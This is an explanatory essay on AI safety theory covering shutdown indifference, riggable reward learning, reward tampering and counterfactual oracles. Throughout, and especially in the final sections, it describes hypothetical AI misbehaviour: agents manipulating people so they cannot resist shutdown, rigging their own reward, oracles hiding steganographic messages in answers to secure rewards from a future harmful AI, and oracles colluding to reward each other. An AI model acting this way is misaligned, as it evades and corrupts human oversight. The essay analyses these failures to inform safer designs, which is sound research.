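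The other objection is that if people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to shut the agent down by other means, such as bombs, in Taylor's example. This would lower U_N when the die lands on a, a case the agent cares about. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from resisting, for instance by manipulating them psychologically beforehand.

Suppose the robot would produce 10 units, people push the button with probability 0.4, and they always destroy the robot if the button fails. With the button blocked, the robot then expects to produce 6 units. If manipulating people reduces output by 1 unit and guarantees that they won't resist, it expects to produce 9. This is the same gain of 3 that led the plain maximiser to disconnect the button. The robot is now indifferent to the button, but it has a motive to disable the backup. The designers could tell people never to use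 bombs when the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring blanks, which make up nearly all of the probability. In the remaining cases, the button has a strange relationship to people's intentions. A form of indifference that did not rely on a causal counterfactual might avoid this, but Taylor was unsure whether one exists.

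A third objection appears in the comments on Taylor and Olah's post. A fair coin lands, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then the button goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button goes down, a staple is worth β if it doesn't, and anything else is worth 0. Ideally, the agent would look at the coin and make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the causal objective is

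½(α P(paperclip) + β P(staple))

because the coin provides no information about a button that something else has set. If α is 3 and β is 2, always making paperclips scores 1.5, while following the coin scores only 1.25. In reality, following the coin would earn 2.5 and always making paperclips earns 1.5.

The coin stands for any warning sign, such as a person reaching for the button several steps before pressing it, or the agent having just been struck by lightning. Ideally, the agent would treat the sign as evidence that its goal is wrong and begin shutting down safely, but causal indifference makes it carry on until the press. Although the designers wanted the agent to ignore effects through the button, and the coin matters only through the button, the agent can't influence the coin and could use it as evidence without influencing the button. The intervention therefore removes useful evidence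 along with the unwanted incentive.

### Riggable events and the wristband robot

The die works because the agent cannot affect how it lands. Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this into a general definition. For an event X, let I_X^π(h) be the probability that X occurs, given the history h so far and a policy π from then on. The event is unriggable if

I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. Otherwise it is riggable. A die roll is unriggable, while a button press is usually riggable. If which reward applies depends on an unriggable event, an agent cannot make the better-paid case more likely.

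Having a wristband is a riggable event for the robot at the concert. The robot rigs it by giving everyone a wristband, because this earns about twice as much reward as judging visitors by their looks. In the full version of the example, the robot also loses a point if it serves someone without a wristband or asks a visitor for identification.

Besides the corrective reward, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two ways to remove this distortion. The policy counterfactual replaces the event X with a new event Y: "X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy π₀". The agent estimates the starting state s from the history and works out how likely X would have been from there:

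I_Y(h) = Σ_s P(s | h) P(X | s, π₀)

Y is unriggable because the agent's actions can provide evidence about the starting state but cannot change it. In the robot example, the policy π₀ is to ask every visitor for identification. Under that policy, a visitor gets a wristband if and only if they are an adult, so Y is the event that the visitor is an adult.

The robot now gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, whatever they are wearing. Judging by looks and then serving the people it believes are adults earns 50/300 on average. Giving everyone a wristband earns 49/300, because the extra wristbands bring a few more penalties but no extra income from drinks. The robot therefore judges by looks. It uses the default policy only to define Y; following that policy would earn −1 on the original reward.

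The designers need a suitable default policy and a model that predicts its results. They also have to accept that the actual event no longer controls the agent. This is a drawback if the robot is meant to obey the wristbands, and a serious one for a shutdown button. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and only impatient overseers would stop an idle machine. The agent then tries to find out whether its overseers are patient. If they are, it may ignore them when they press the button in alarm at what it actually did.

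The causal counterfactual keeps the actual event in control. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀, and pays

I_Y₁ R₁ + I_Y₀ R₀

where R₁ is the reward meant for X and R₀ the reward meant for its absence. Armstrong and O'Rourke set three conditions:

- The probability of Y₁ never exceeds the lowest probability that any policy could give X, and likewise for Y₀ and the absence of X.
- Y₁ is statistically independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
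- No history lets the agent rule out both Y₁ and Y₀.

Once X is certain to happen, Y₀ is impossible, so the agent maximises R₁, and it maximises R₀ if X is certain not to happen. Taylor's die has this structure, with the forced press as Y₁ and the blocked press as Y₀.

For the concert, the two events are "a human checked this visitor, who is an adult" and "a human checked this visitor, who is a minor". The 1% of visitors whom a human checks always get the right wristband status, whatever the robot did at the door, so handing out extra wristbands doesn't increase drink income in the cases that count. The robot judges visitors by their looks to keep its penalties low, and later serves whoever has a wristband. Serving a visitor who looked like an adult, received a wristband and brought no penalty adds only 2/299 to the robot's expected reward, but that is still better than refusing.

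The third condition is why the checks have to stay hidden unless they lead to a penalty. If the robot knew that nobody had checked a visitor, serving and refusing that visitor would both be worth 0. The second condition fails in Taylor's bomb example. People resort to bombs when the button is blocked, so the blocked press and U_N are not independent. A designer using the causal counterfactual therefore needs a rare event that doesn't itself change how people treat the agent.

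### Learning a reward function without influencing it

An agent that learns its reward function from people can have the same incentive to rig what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is riggable because the child's policy changes the reward function it expects to learn.

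In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over possible environments. This holds in the example if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either one reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child has an even chance of either career whomever it asks. Yet in the environments where the parents disagree, its choice of parent still determines what it learns.

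A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never cause this kind of certain loss, and that every riggable process would cause it under some relabelling of its reward functions.

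An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it gets a point if the other side wins. The goal is still a white win or a black win with probability ½ each, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

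Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But the uninfluenceable process can be one that no designer would choose, so an agent that cannot influence its goal can still learn the wrong one. In the example of the child with four equally likely combinations of answers, a matching process assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker".

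Their general method for making a process uninfluenceable is the policy counterfactual again. They illustrate it with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone wrote there an hour ago can't affect its goal. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if its goal is what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, then writing in the envelope achieves nothing. Formally, for a default policy π, the reward function in environment μ has probability

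P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

where P(R | h) comes from the original learning process. Armstrong and colleagues regard the counterfactual oracle as a version of the same idea.

They tested the construction in a small grid world with the father one square from the agent and the mother two squares away on the other side. Money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor lie one square away, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's correct goal is whatever she would say. The table gives each agent's average reward by that standard after learning.

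| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
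| Certain to agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking either parent, even though it can predict that both would say "doctor". Until it asks, its learning process gives each career a probability of ½, and half of the banker's 10 points is more than the doctor's 1. These results measure success by the mother's answer, so they show the harm from influencing the process only if the default policy picks out the right goal.

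*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to an agent whose reward function a user can update. In the paper's grid world, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, or change it directly by standing on certain squares. A standard agent sets the reward for both objects to +1 and collects everything.

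A counterfactual agent instead maximises the reward function it would have ended up with under a fixed safe policy. Here that policy is to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user makes updates, it can work out that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that such an agent would influence its actual reward function only to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This conclusion assumes that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, provides no information about how the world works, and rewards only states of the world. The first assumption would fail if an agent could change its reward function to convince others that it was willing to cooperate. Even when all three hold, the remaining incentive may be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate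 the user to learn more.

The agent also needs causal relationships that it can learn and that stay the same under the safe policy. As with the policy counterfactual, it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under that policy. For example, if the agent's own behaviour reveals a flaw in its goal, the user's correction may not count. Everitt and colleagues suggest also making the agent ignore the effect of future changes to the learning process when it plans. It would then have no reason to resist such changes, and the user could switch to a process that simply outputs the current reward function.

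Later work also defines influence by comparison with a default policy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change over time. It calls a person's reward function uninfluenceable if every policy the agent could follow leads to the same distribution of changes as doing nothing.

### What causal indifference guarantees

Carey and Everitt compare utility indifference and causal indifference in one framework. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

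- Obedience: if someone intervenes to request a shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never request one. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent gives the human non-negative expected utility. When the human would be better off stopping the agent, vigilance ensures a request and obedience ensures a shutdown, so the agent continues only when this is at least as good for the human as stopping. Caution ensures that stopping does no harm on average. The result depends on all three properties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025)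 shows that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent in general.

Utility indifference guarantees only a weaker form of shutdown instructability, which covers only requests that actually occur. Causal indifference provides the full form if some obedient policy exists and the policies that are best under the causal objective keep the human vigilant and the agent cautious. It doesn't require assuming that the agent can obey regardless of its earlier actions, or that every instruction has a positive probability. The agent then obeys even a request that would never have occurred without an intervention.

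The proof uses a large penalty k for failing to shut down. Any policy that might disobey under do(M = 1) loses k times the probability of disobedience. If k is large enough, this loss outweighs anything the agent could gain from U_N, so an obedient policy always scores higher. Creating a subagent that ignores shutdown requests counts as disobedience, so the agent avoids that too. Under utility indifference, the penalty has no effect on the agent's first choice.

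Both results assume that an indifferent agent leaves the human vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which it does not. A human is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. They request one exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask. The agent's reward is higher if it manipulates the human, even when an intervention fixes the request. Both kinds of indifferent agent therefore manipulate the human and then obey whatever request they receive. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than if the agent were shut down.

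In this example, the agent manipulates the human for a benefit other than avoiding shutdown, and corrupts the request as a side effect. Causal indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the request, but it gives the agent no reason to protect the request from the effects of its other actions, or to tell the human what they need to know.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to explicit constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. It yields a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one is possible. But the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and designers who could write that function could have the agent maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximating the constraints, for example by training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans and by favouring actions with small or reversible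 effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their guarantee requires the human to be vigilant with probability one.

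## Counterfactual oracles and answers nobody reads

An oracle can only answer questions, but it can still influence the world because people read its answers and act on them. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to use that influence, because it can earn a reward only when a rare random event hides its answer from everyone. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) described the design and trained a small example. The random event works much like Taylor's three-sided die, but Armstrong and O'Rourke don't cite Taylor, so any influence is undocumented.

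### Answers that make themselves true

If people act on an oracle's answers, it can be accurate either by working out what will happen or by giving an answer that brings about what it describes. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an oracle evaluated on accuracy therefore has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Even a tiny reaction to a forecast can greatly change which forecast is accurate. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor reads a forecast of the size of a gift and then gives £1 more than the forecast, up to a maximum of £2,000,000. The only accurate forecast is £2,000,000, and it would still be if the donor added a penny instead of a pound.

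A forecast is self-confirming if it comes true once people know about it. Some questions have several self-confirming answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. In Heitzig's numerical version, announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that number correct.

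An oracle that maximizes its score won't necessarily choose any of the three. In the same example, announcing that success is impossible lowers its probability to 0.05, and announcing that it is certain raises it to 0.95. Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its answer and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average penalty is then 0.09 for announcing 0.1 but only 0.05 for announcing 0. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the outcome easier to predict. Announcing 1 also gives an average penalty of 0.05, so the score doesn't favor the founder's success over her failure.

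Economists were already studying such forecasts in the 1950s. Heitzig recounts that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Their proofs show that at least one correct forecast exists, but there may be several, in which case the forecaster has to choose among them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, more pessimistically, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer, e, would lead its users to release it, which would give it the highest possible reward. A design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe with weaker systems, though they don't claim that such an answer exists. An ordinary oracle would choose e. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to choose e, but also its motive to answer well.

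### Paying only for hidden answers

Let F be the quantity the question is about, such as a company's share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. After the oracle answers, a random process erases the answer with a small probability. Let E be the event that the answer is erased.

Usually there is no erasure. The oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer stores the answer, waits until it can look up the true value of F in a source chosen in advance, and pays a reward S(F, o) for accuracy. With I_E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

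R = I_E · S(F, o)

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a standard family of these rules, with one rule for each strictly convex, differentiable function g:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

To see why this works, let m be the expected value of F. The expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point where they touch, so the expected score is below g(m) unless o = m, when it equals g(m).

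If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². This is the negative of the squared error, plus a term that the oracle can't affect when nobody reads its answer. Suppose F is equally likely to be 4 or 8. Answering 6 gives a squared error of 4 in both cases, while answering 8 gives a squared error of either 16 or 0, which averages 8.

The oracle's expected reward for an answer o is

E[R | o] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E, o]

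Because the erasure is random, P(E) doesn't depend on o. Because nobody reads an erased answer, the answer doesn't affect F either, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). The oracle is left with an ordinary forecasting problem, and since S is proper, its best answer is

o = E(F | E)

This is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. P(E) only scales the expected reward, so the best answer is the same whether the chance of erasure is one in a thousand or one in two. The oracle gains nothing by giving the escape message e. If e is erased, nobody reads it, so nobody releases the oracle. If people read e, the oracle has already received its reward of 0 and shut down.

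Two papers describe the design with causal influence diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) treats it as alternating between two modes. In read mode, the oracle can influence the world but has no incentive to, because its reward is always 0. In reward mode, it has an incentive but can't act on it, because nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a twin network, a diagram that contains the actual world and a counterfactual copy in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the copy, so no path leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, and the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

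The argument also requires the oracle's objective to cover only the current question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a reader imagines an oracle that answers every question with a message that would persuade its user, Alice, to release it. Erasures would only delay this, because Alice would eventually read the message. Armstrong replies that each question is a separate episode that ends before Alice reads anything, so the oracle's reward can't depend on what she does next. The reader objects that this assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong answers that designers define the reward and can train the oracle in episodes. Even so, a trained system might pursue something other than its reward.

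### Effective disbelief

The oracle answers as if people will never read its answer, even when it knows that they almost certainly will. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief in their paper on indifference methods. The theorem behind it is that an agent whose reward is constant whenever some unriggable event happens acts as if that event were impossible. This also explains the bad bets of Taylor's agent.

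Let Z be such an event. Suppose the agent receives a constant c if Z happens and its normal reward R otherwise, and call this combined reward R′. After a history h, a policy π has expected reward

E[R′ | h, π] = c · P(Z | h) + P(not Z | h) · E[R | not Z, h, π]

Since Z is unriggable, neither probability depends on π, so the first term is the same for every policy. The second term is E[R | not Z, h, π] multiplied by a number that is also the same for every policy. If this number is positive, the policies that maximise R′ are exactly those that maximise E[R | not Z, h, π]. An agent that wanted R and was certain that Z would never happen would maximise the same quantity, so the two agents behave identically.

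For the oracle, Z is the event that there is no erasure, c is 0 and R is the accuracy score.

If the oracle could affect the chance of an erasure, the probabilities would differ between policies and the proof would fail. Suppose the score is the negative squared error. With an expected squared error of 4 and a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle's expected score is -0.04. Preventing all erasures would raise it to 0, so the oracle would have an incentive to interfere with the random process.

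Armstrong and O'Rourke also use effective disbelief to correct the wristband robot. They reward it only when a human checks the visitor, so it acts as if a human checked everyone. As with the causal counterfactual, it then gains nothing from extra wristbands and judges visitors by their looks.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It took a company as input and output a forecast of that company's profit. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits range from 25 for the first company to 0 for the last.

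If people do read it, investors and customers respond to the forecast. A company with an unread profit of u then makes

0.7u + 0.6o

where o is the forecast. Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read a forecast, and the oracle predicts 6. The profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published forecast is 1.8 too low. A self-confirming forecast p would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5.

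| Unread profit | Trained oracle's forecast | Profit once people read it | Self-confirming forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network learned only from episodes with an erasure. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in those where people read the forecast. More training can't remove the remaining error, because a fully trained network forecasts u while the profit becomes 1.3u. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error for read forecasts settles at about 19.

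A network trained on forecasts that people read could instead drift to the self-confirming value without planning to influence anyone. Suppose it first forecasts a profit of 6 for the company in the example, then always forecasts the profit it last observed. Its next two forecasts are 7.8 and 8.88, and each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5. Its error also approaches zero, but only because its own forecasts have raised the profit.

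An oracle that deliberately chose the forecasts people read could behave more strangely under some scoring rules. If its penalty is the squared error, its best forecast for this company is 10.5. If it instead receives F² − (F − o)², its score is 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps growing as the forecast rises, because the extra F² rewards the oracle for making profits large. After an erasure, the oracle can't affect F, so its best forecast is 6 under both rules.

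The network in the experiment was far too simple to plan an escape or manipulate investors. The experiment illustrates what a counterfactual oracle's answers mean, but it does not test whether the design would restrain a system capable of manipulation.

### Choosing questions

An automatic scorer has to judge an erased answer, so the question must concern something people can specify precisely and measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the scorer. If nobody would run the test, the oracle has no incentive to get the answer right, even though its users will probably read it.

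Answers can be as long as the users like, and one erasure can cover several questions. The oracle then receives the sum of its scores. It can also report the most likely value of a variable X together with its probability. For a reported value x and probability o, the reward is

R = I_E · S_g(I_{X=x}, o)

where I_{X=x} is 1 if X turns out to equal x, and g is increasing as well as convex. Whichever value the oracle names, it does best to report that value's true probability, p, and its expected score after an erasure is then g(p). Since g is increasing, the oracle names the value with the highest probability. With g(o) = o² and three possible values that have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming them would score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively.

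The design is well suited to predicting the results of work that people could do themselves. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best questions submitted for counterfactual oracles took this form, and that Wei Dai won the $350 prize for them. For example, researchers could commit to working on a problem for a year whenever an erasure hid the oracle's answer, and an automatic system could compare their report with the oracle's prediction of it. Without an erasure, they could read the predicted report at once. If the chance of an erasure were 1%, each question would require an average of 1% of a year's work.

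Counterfactual oracles are also useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-negating. When an oracle reports that a bridge would probably collapse if nobody read its answer, engineers can repair the bridge and prevent the collapse. The paper also proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model.

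Users must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. Suppose they would do this for the company whose profit is 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and the second oracle would forecast 6. If they read that forecast, the profit is 7.8, so the first oracle does better by answering 7.8. Its answer, E(F | E₁), depends on what people learn from the second oracle. The users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are erased.

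A commenter on Armstrong's announcement suggests that the oracle could assume nobody will read any of its future answers either, so Alice could safely ask again. Armstrong replies that every answer would then describe a very unlikely world in which Alice keeps asking and never receives an answer. Alice would probably behave oddly in that world. Armstrong prefers to limit repeated questions.

The design can't serve people who want to know what will happen after they act on the answer. Heitzig argues that someone who asks an oracle a question expects to read the reply, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it describes a situation the asker won't be in. In the startup example, the probability of success is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.4, but reading this would lower the probability to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and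 further repetition would eventually lead to 0.1, a self-confirming value that stays correct when announced.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, so that it cannot choose among self-confirming answers. In the simplest version, the set is the interval from the probability if no answer is given to the self-confirming value that repeated announcements would reach. For the founder, this would be 0.1 to 0.4, provided she reacts to a range no more extremely than to the individual numbers in it.

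Armstrong and O'Rourke have a different design, the low-bandwidth oracle, for questions about what happens once people know the answer. People read its answers and reward it for accuracy, but it has to choose from a short list of answers they believe are safe. For example, they could fund the research project it names and one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice performed. The oracle can still influence outcomes, since naming a share may push up the share's price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people know what the oracle said.

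### Training on randomly chosen episodes

In machine learning, an erasure amounts to choosing an episode for training. After the system produces an output, a random draw determines whether to train on it. In a training episode, the output stays hidden until people or a measuring device have produced the correct label, and the system then updates on the difference between the output and the label. The people who produce the label may see the question but not the output, because seeing it could influence the label. In all other episodes, people use the output and the system doesn't learn from what follows.

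This is online supervised learning, in which the system learns from labelled examples and keeps learning while in use. It can therefore adapt when the world changes, though its answers may be poor until it does. Skipping the update has the same effect on the best answer as a reward of 0, because a constant reward favours no answer over another. The network in the company experiment also learned only from erased episodes.

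The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether a plain sequence predictor could replace the reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concludes that it can. After an erasure, the predictor receives a special message e. Given the history so far, it must always predict the next observation as if it had just received e. If the hidden prediction doesn't leak, the probability of that observation after e doesn't depend on what the system predicts. Armstrong adds that comparing the prediction that assumes an erasure with one that doesn't would show how far a published prediction could manipulate events. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read the prediction, these predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

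Armstrong treats the oracle as a special case of an agent that ignores one route of influence. Let b be the variable on the excluded route, such as whether people read the prediction, and let â be a default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_β P(b = β | â) E[S | b = β, a]

where S is the score and β ranges over the possible values of b. The default action determines how likely each value of b is, and the chosen action determines everything else. Armstrong suggests using the same formula to stop an agent from influencing a shutdown button or the process by which it learns its reward.

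A more recent proposal by Bengio and colleagues also keeps the effects of answers out of training. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, with no learning signal from what happens after people use its answers. They want to make the system unlikely to develop preferences, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a system that already has the goal of escaping. Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from the "counter-factual disconnection" approach in a 2017 paper by James Babcock and colleagues on containing AI systems.

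Christiano's counterfactual oversight applies random training to human judgement. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, an autonomous system that needs human feedback consults a human with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it does so, it predicts what a consulted human would say and acts on the prediction. At that rate, a fleet of machines making a million decisions a day would need about ten human judgements a day. The human could take much longer over each one than a normal overseer, because the system doesn't have to wait for the actual feedback before acting.

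Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the rate to zero. Overseers who are almost never consulted may forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs examples to learn from. A system that understands people poorly would still make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. It could also try to bypass the human, so this oversight, like any other kind, requires a system that has no motive to bypass it or is unable to.

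Drawing the training cases at random also protects against a common problem in supervised learning: developers usually collect training data before they deploy the system, and by then the data may be out of date or contain patterns that no longer hold. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes choosing whether to label a case after the system has made its decision. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently in the cases that will be labelled, so good behaviour in training implies good behaviour in use. Christiano expects this to be more than most applications need, and would be surprised if researchers ever had to make the draw cryptographically secure.

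The guarantee applies to behaviour over many cases, so it offers little protection against a rare but disastrous mistake. If the system makes such a mistake once in a million decisions and people label 1% of its decisions, they will label the first such mistake after 100 million decisions on average. By then, they will probably have acted on about 99 other such mistakes.

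## How a counterfactual oracle can still go wrong

The case for the counterfactual oracle depends on two claims. The first is that, after an erasure, the answer affects neither the quantity it predicts nor the way the oracle is scored. This can fail when other AI systems are around or when the oracle can access its scorer. The second is that the oracle's only goal is a high score on the current question, and whether this holds depends on what training produces.

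### Independent oracles

One careful group can follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The rule is harder to follow if several firms each use an oracle to forecast the same share prices, with separate random erasures. When an erasure hides one firm's forecast, clients of the other firms still read those firms' forecasts.

Take the company that makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read a forecast of o. Suppose two oracles each have a separate 1% chance of erasure, and people react to whichever forecast they can still see. After an erasure, an oracle faces a 99% chance that people are reading the other one's forecast. If both oracles settle on the same answer o, then

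o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o)

which gives o ≈ 10.39. A lone oracle would answer 6, and the self-confirming forecast is 10.5, so the second oracle undoes almost all of the protection. Neither oracle plans to influence anyone. Each simply learns to be accurate in the episodes that count towards its score.

If a question has several self-confirming answers, the oracles' history can determine which one they reach. Heitzig's example of a startup founder has three such answers, at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the chance of erasure is one in a thousand, two oracles that keep learning from each other's published forecasts could settle near 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where they started.

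The obvious remedy is for all the oracles to share one random draw, so that an erasure hides every forecast at once and the best answer in the example is 6 again. Keeping separate draws and scoring only when every oracle has an erasure would also work, but with three oracles and a 1% chance each, that would happen only once in a million questions. A shared draw requires competing firms to cooperate, and someone has to list every oracle whose forecasts could matter.

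*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead removes the incentive to influence outcomes by scoring predictors against each other in a zero-sum contest. If a forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, the forecaster gains nothing from the change as long as its rivals can predict the new outcome equally well.

### A later AI that pays for the answer

An erasure hides the answer from people, but the scorer has to store it until the true value is known. Another AI could read it in the meantime. Armstrong analysed a danger this creates, which one of his readers had pointed out. Suppose an oracle predicts some quantity two days ahead, and an AI with harmful goals will escape human control in one day's time whatever the oracle says. The problem then arises as follows:

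1. An erasure hides the oracle's answer, and the scorer stores it.
2. A day later, the harmful AI takes control. It can make the quantity match the stored answer, or give the oracle the maximum reward directly.
3. It does this only if the answer contains a message that would have led human readers to build a harmful AI sooner.
4. The oracle foresees this, so its best answer contains the message, perhaps hidden in the last few digits of a number.
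5. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether there will be an erasure. It therefore gives the same answer when people do read it, and they build the AI early.

The proof that the oracle is safe assumes E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), but here the quantity depends on the answer even though no person has read it.

The oracle might accept such a deal even if it is unlikely to get the reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on average after an erasure, the maximum score is 1, and hiding a message lowers the score by 0.0001 because the answer is less accurate. Including the message then raises the oracle's expected score if the chance of a reward from the later AI is more than about one in a thousand.

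The oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning, since its answer causes the reward. The later AI's reasoning is more unusual, because it rewards the oracle when nobody has read the message, so the reward can't get the AI built any sooner. Its reason is that AIs that would give the reward get built earlier in the cases where people do read the answer. Wei Dai pointed out that this resembles a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, in which a coin lands tails and a stranger asks you for $100. The stranger explains that if the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000, but only if you were the kind of person who would pay after tails. The scheme works only if the later AI is willing to pay in cases like this.

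Deals between an oracle and a future AI can also form a chain backwards in time. If the first oracle's message could bring about an earlier AI, an oracle that ran a day before could make the same deal with that AI, and so on. Each step requires the oracles' prediction periods to overlap, and each message must produce a sufficiently powerful AI before the earlier oracle's period ends. The chain can make a harmful AI arrive sooner, but it can start only if one was coming anyway.

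Armstrong suggested several partial remedies, though he did not think any of them solved the problem cleanly. If the oracle predicted only a few minutes ahead, an AI would have almost no time to take over and reward it. If no oracle's prediction period included a certain date, the chain could not pass that date. The designers could also give the oracle its reward in instalments, discount later ones steeply, and cancel them all if people shut the oracle down because a takeover seemed imminent. For example, if each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, everything after the tenth day carries only about 0.1% of the total weight. An AI that took over then could give the oracle little reward, and the oracle would risk losing much more.

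### Oracles that reward each other

Two oracles with separate erasures could lead people to build a harmful AI that would not otherwise have existed. Each oracle includes in its answer a design for an AI that will reward the other. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people will probably still read the second's and build the AI it describes, which will then reward the first oracle.

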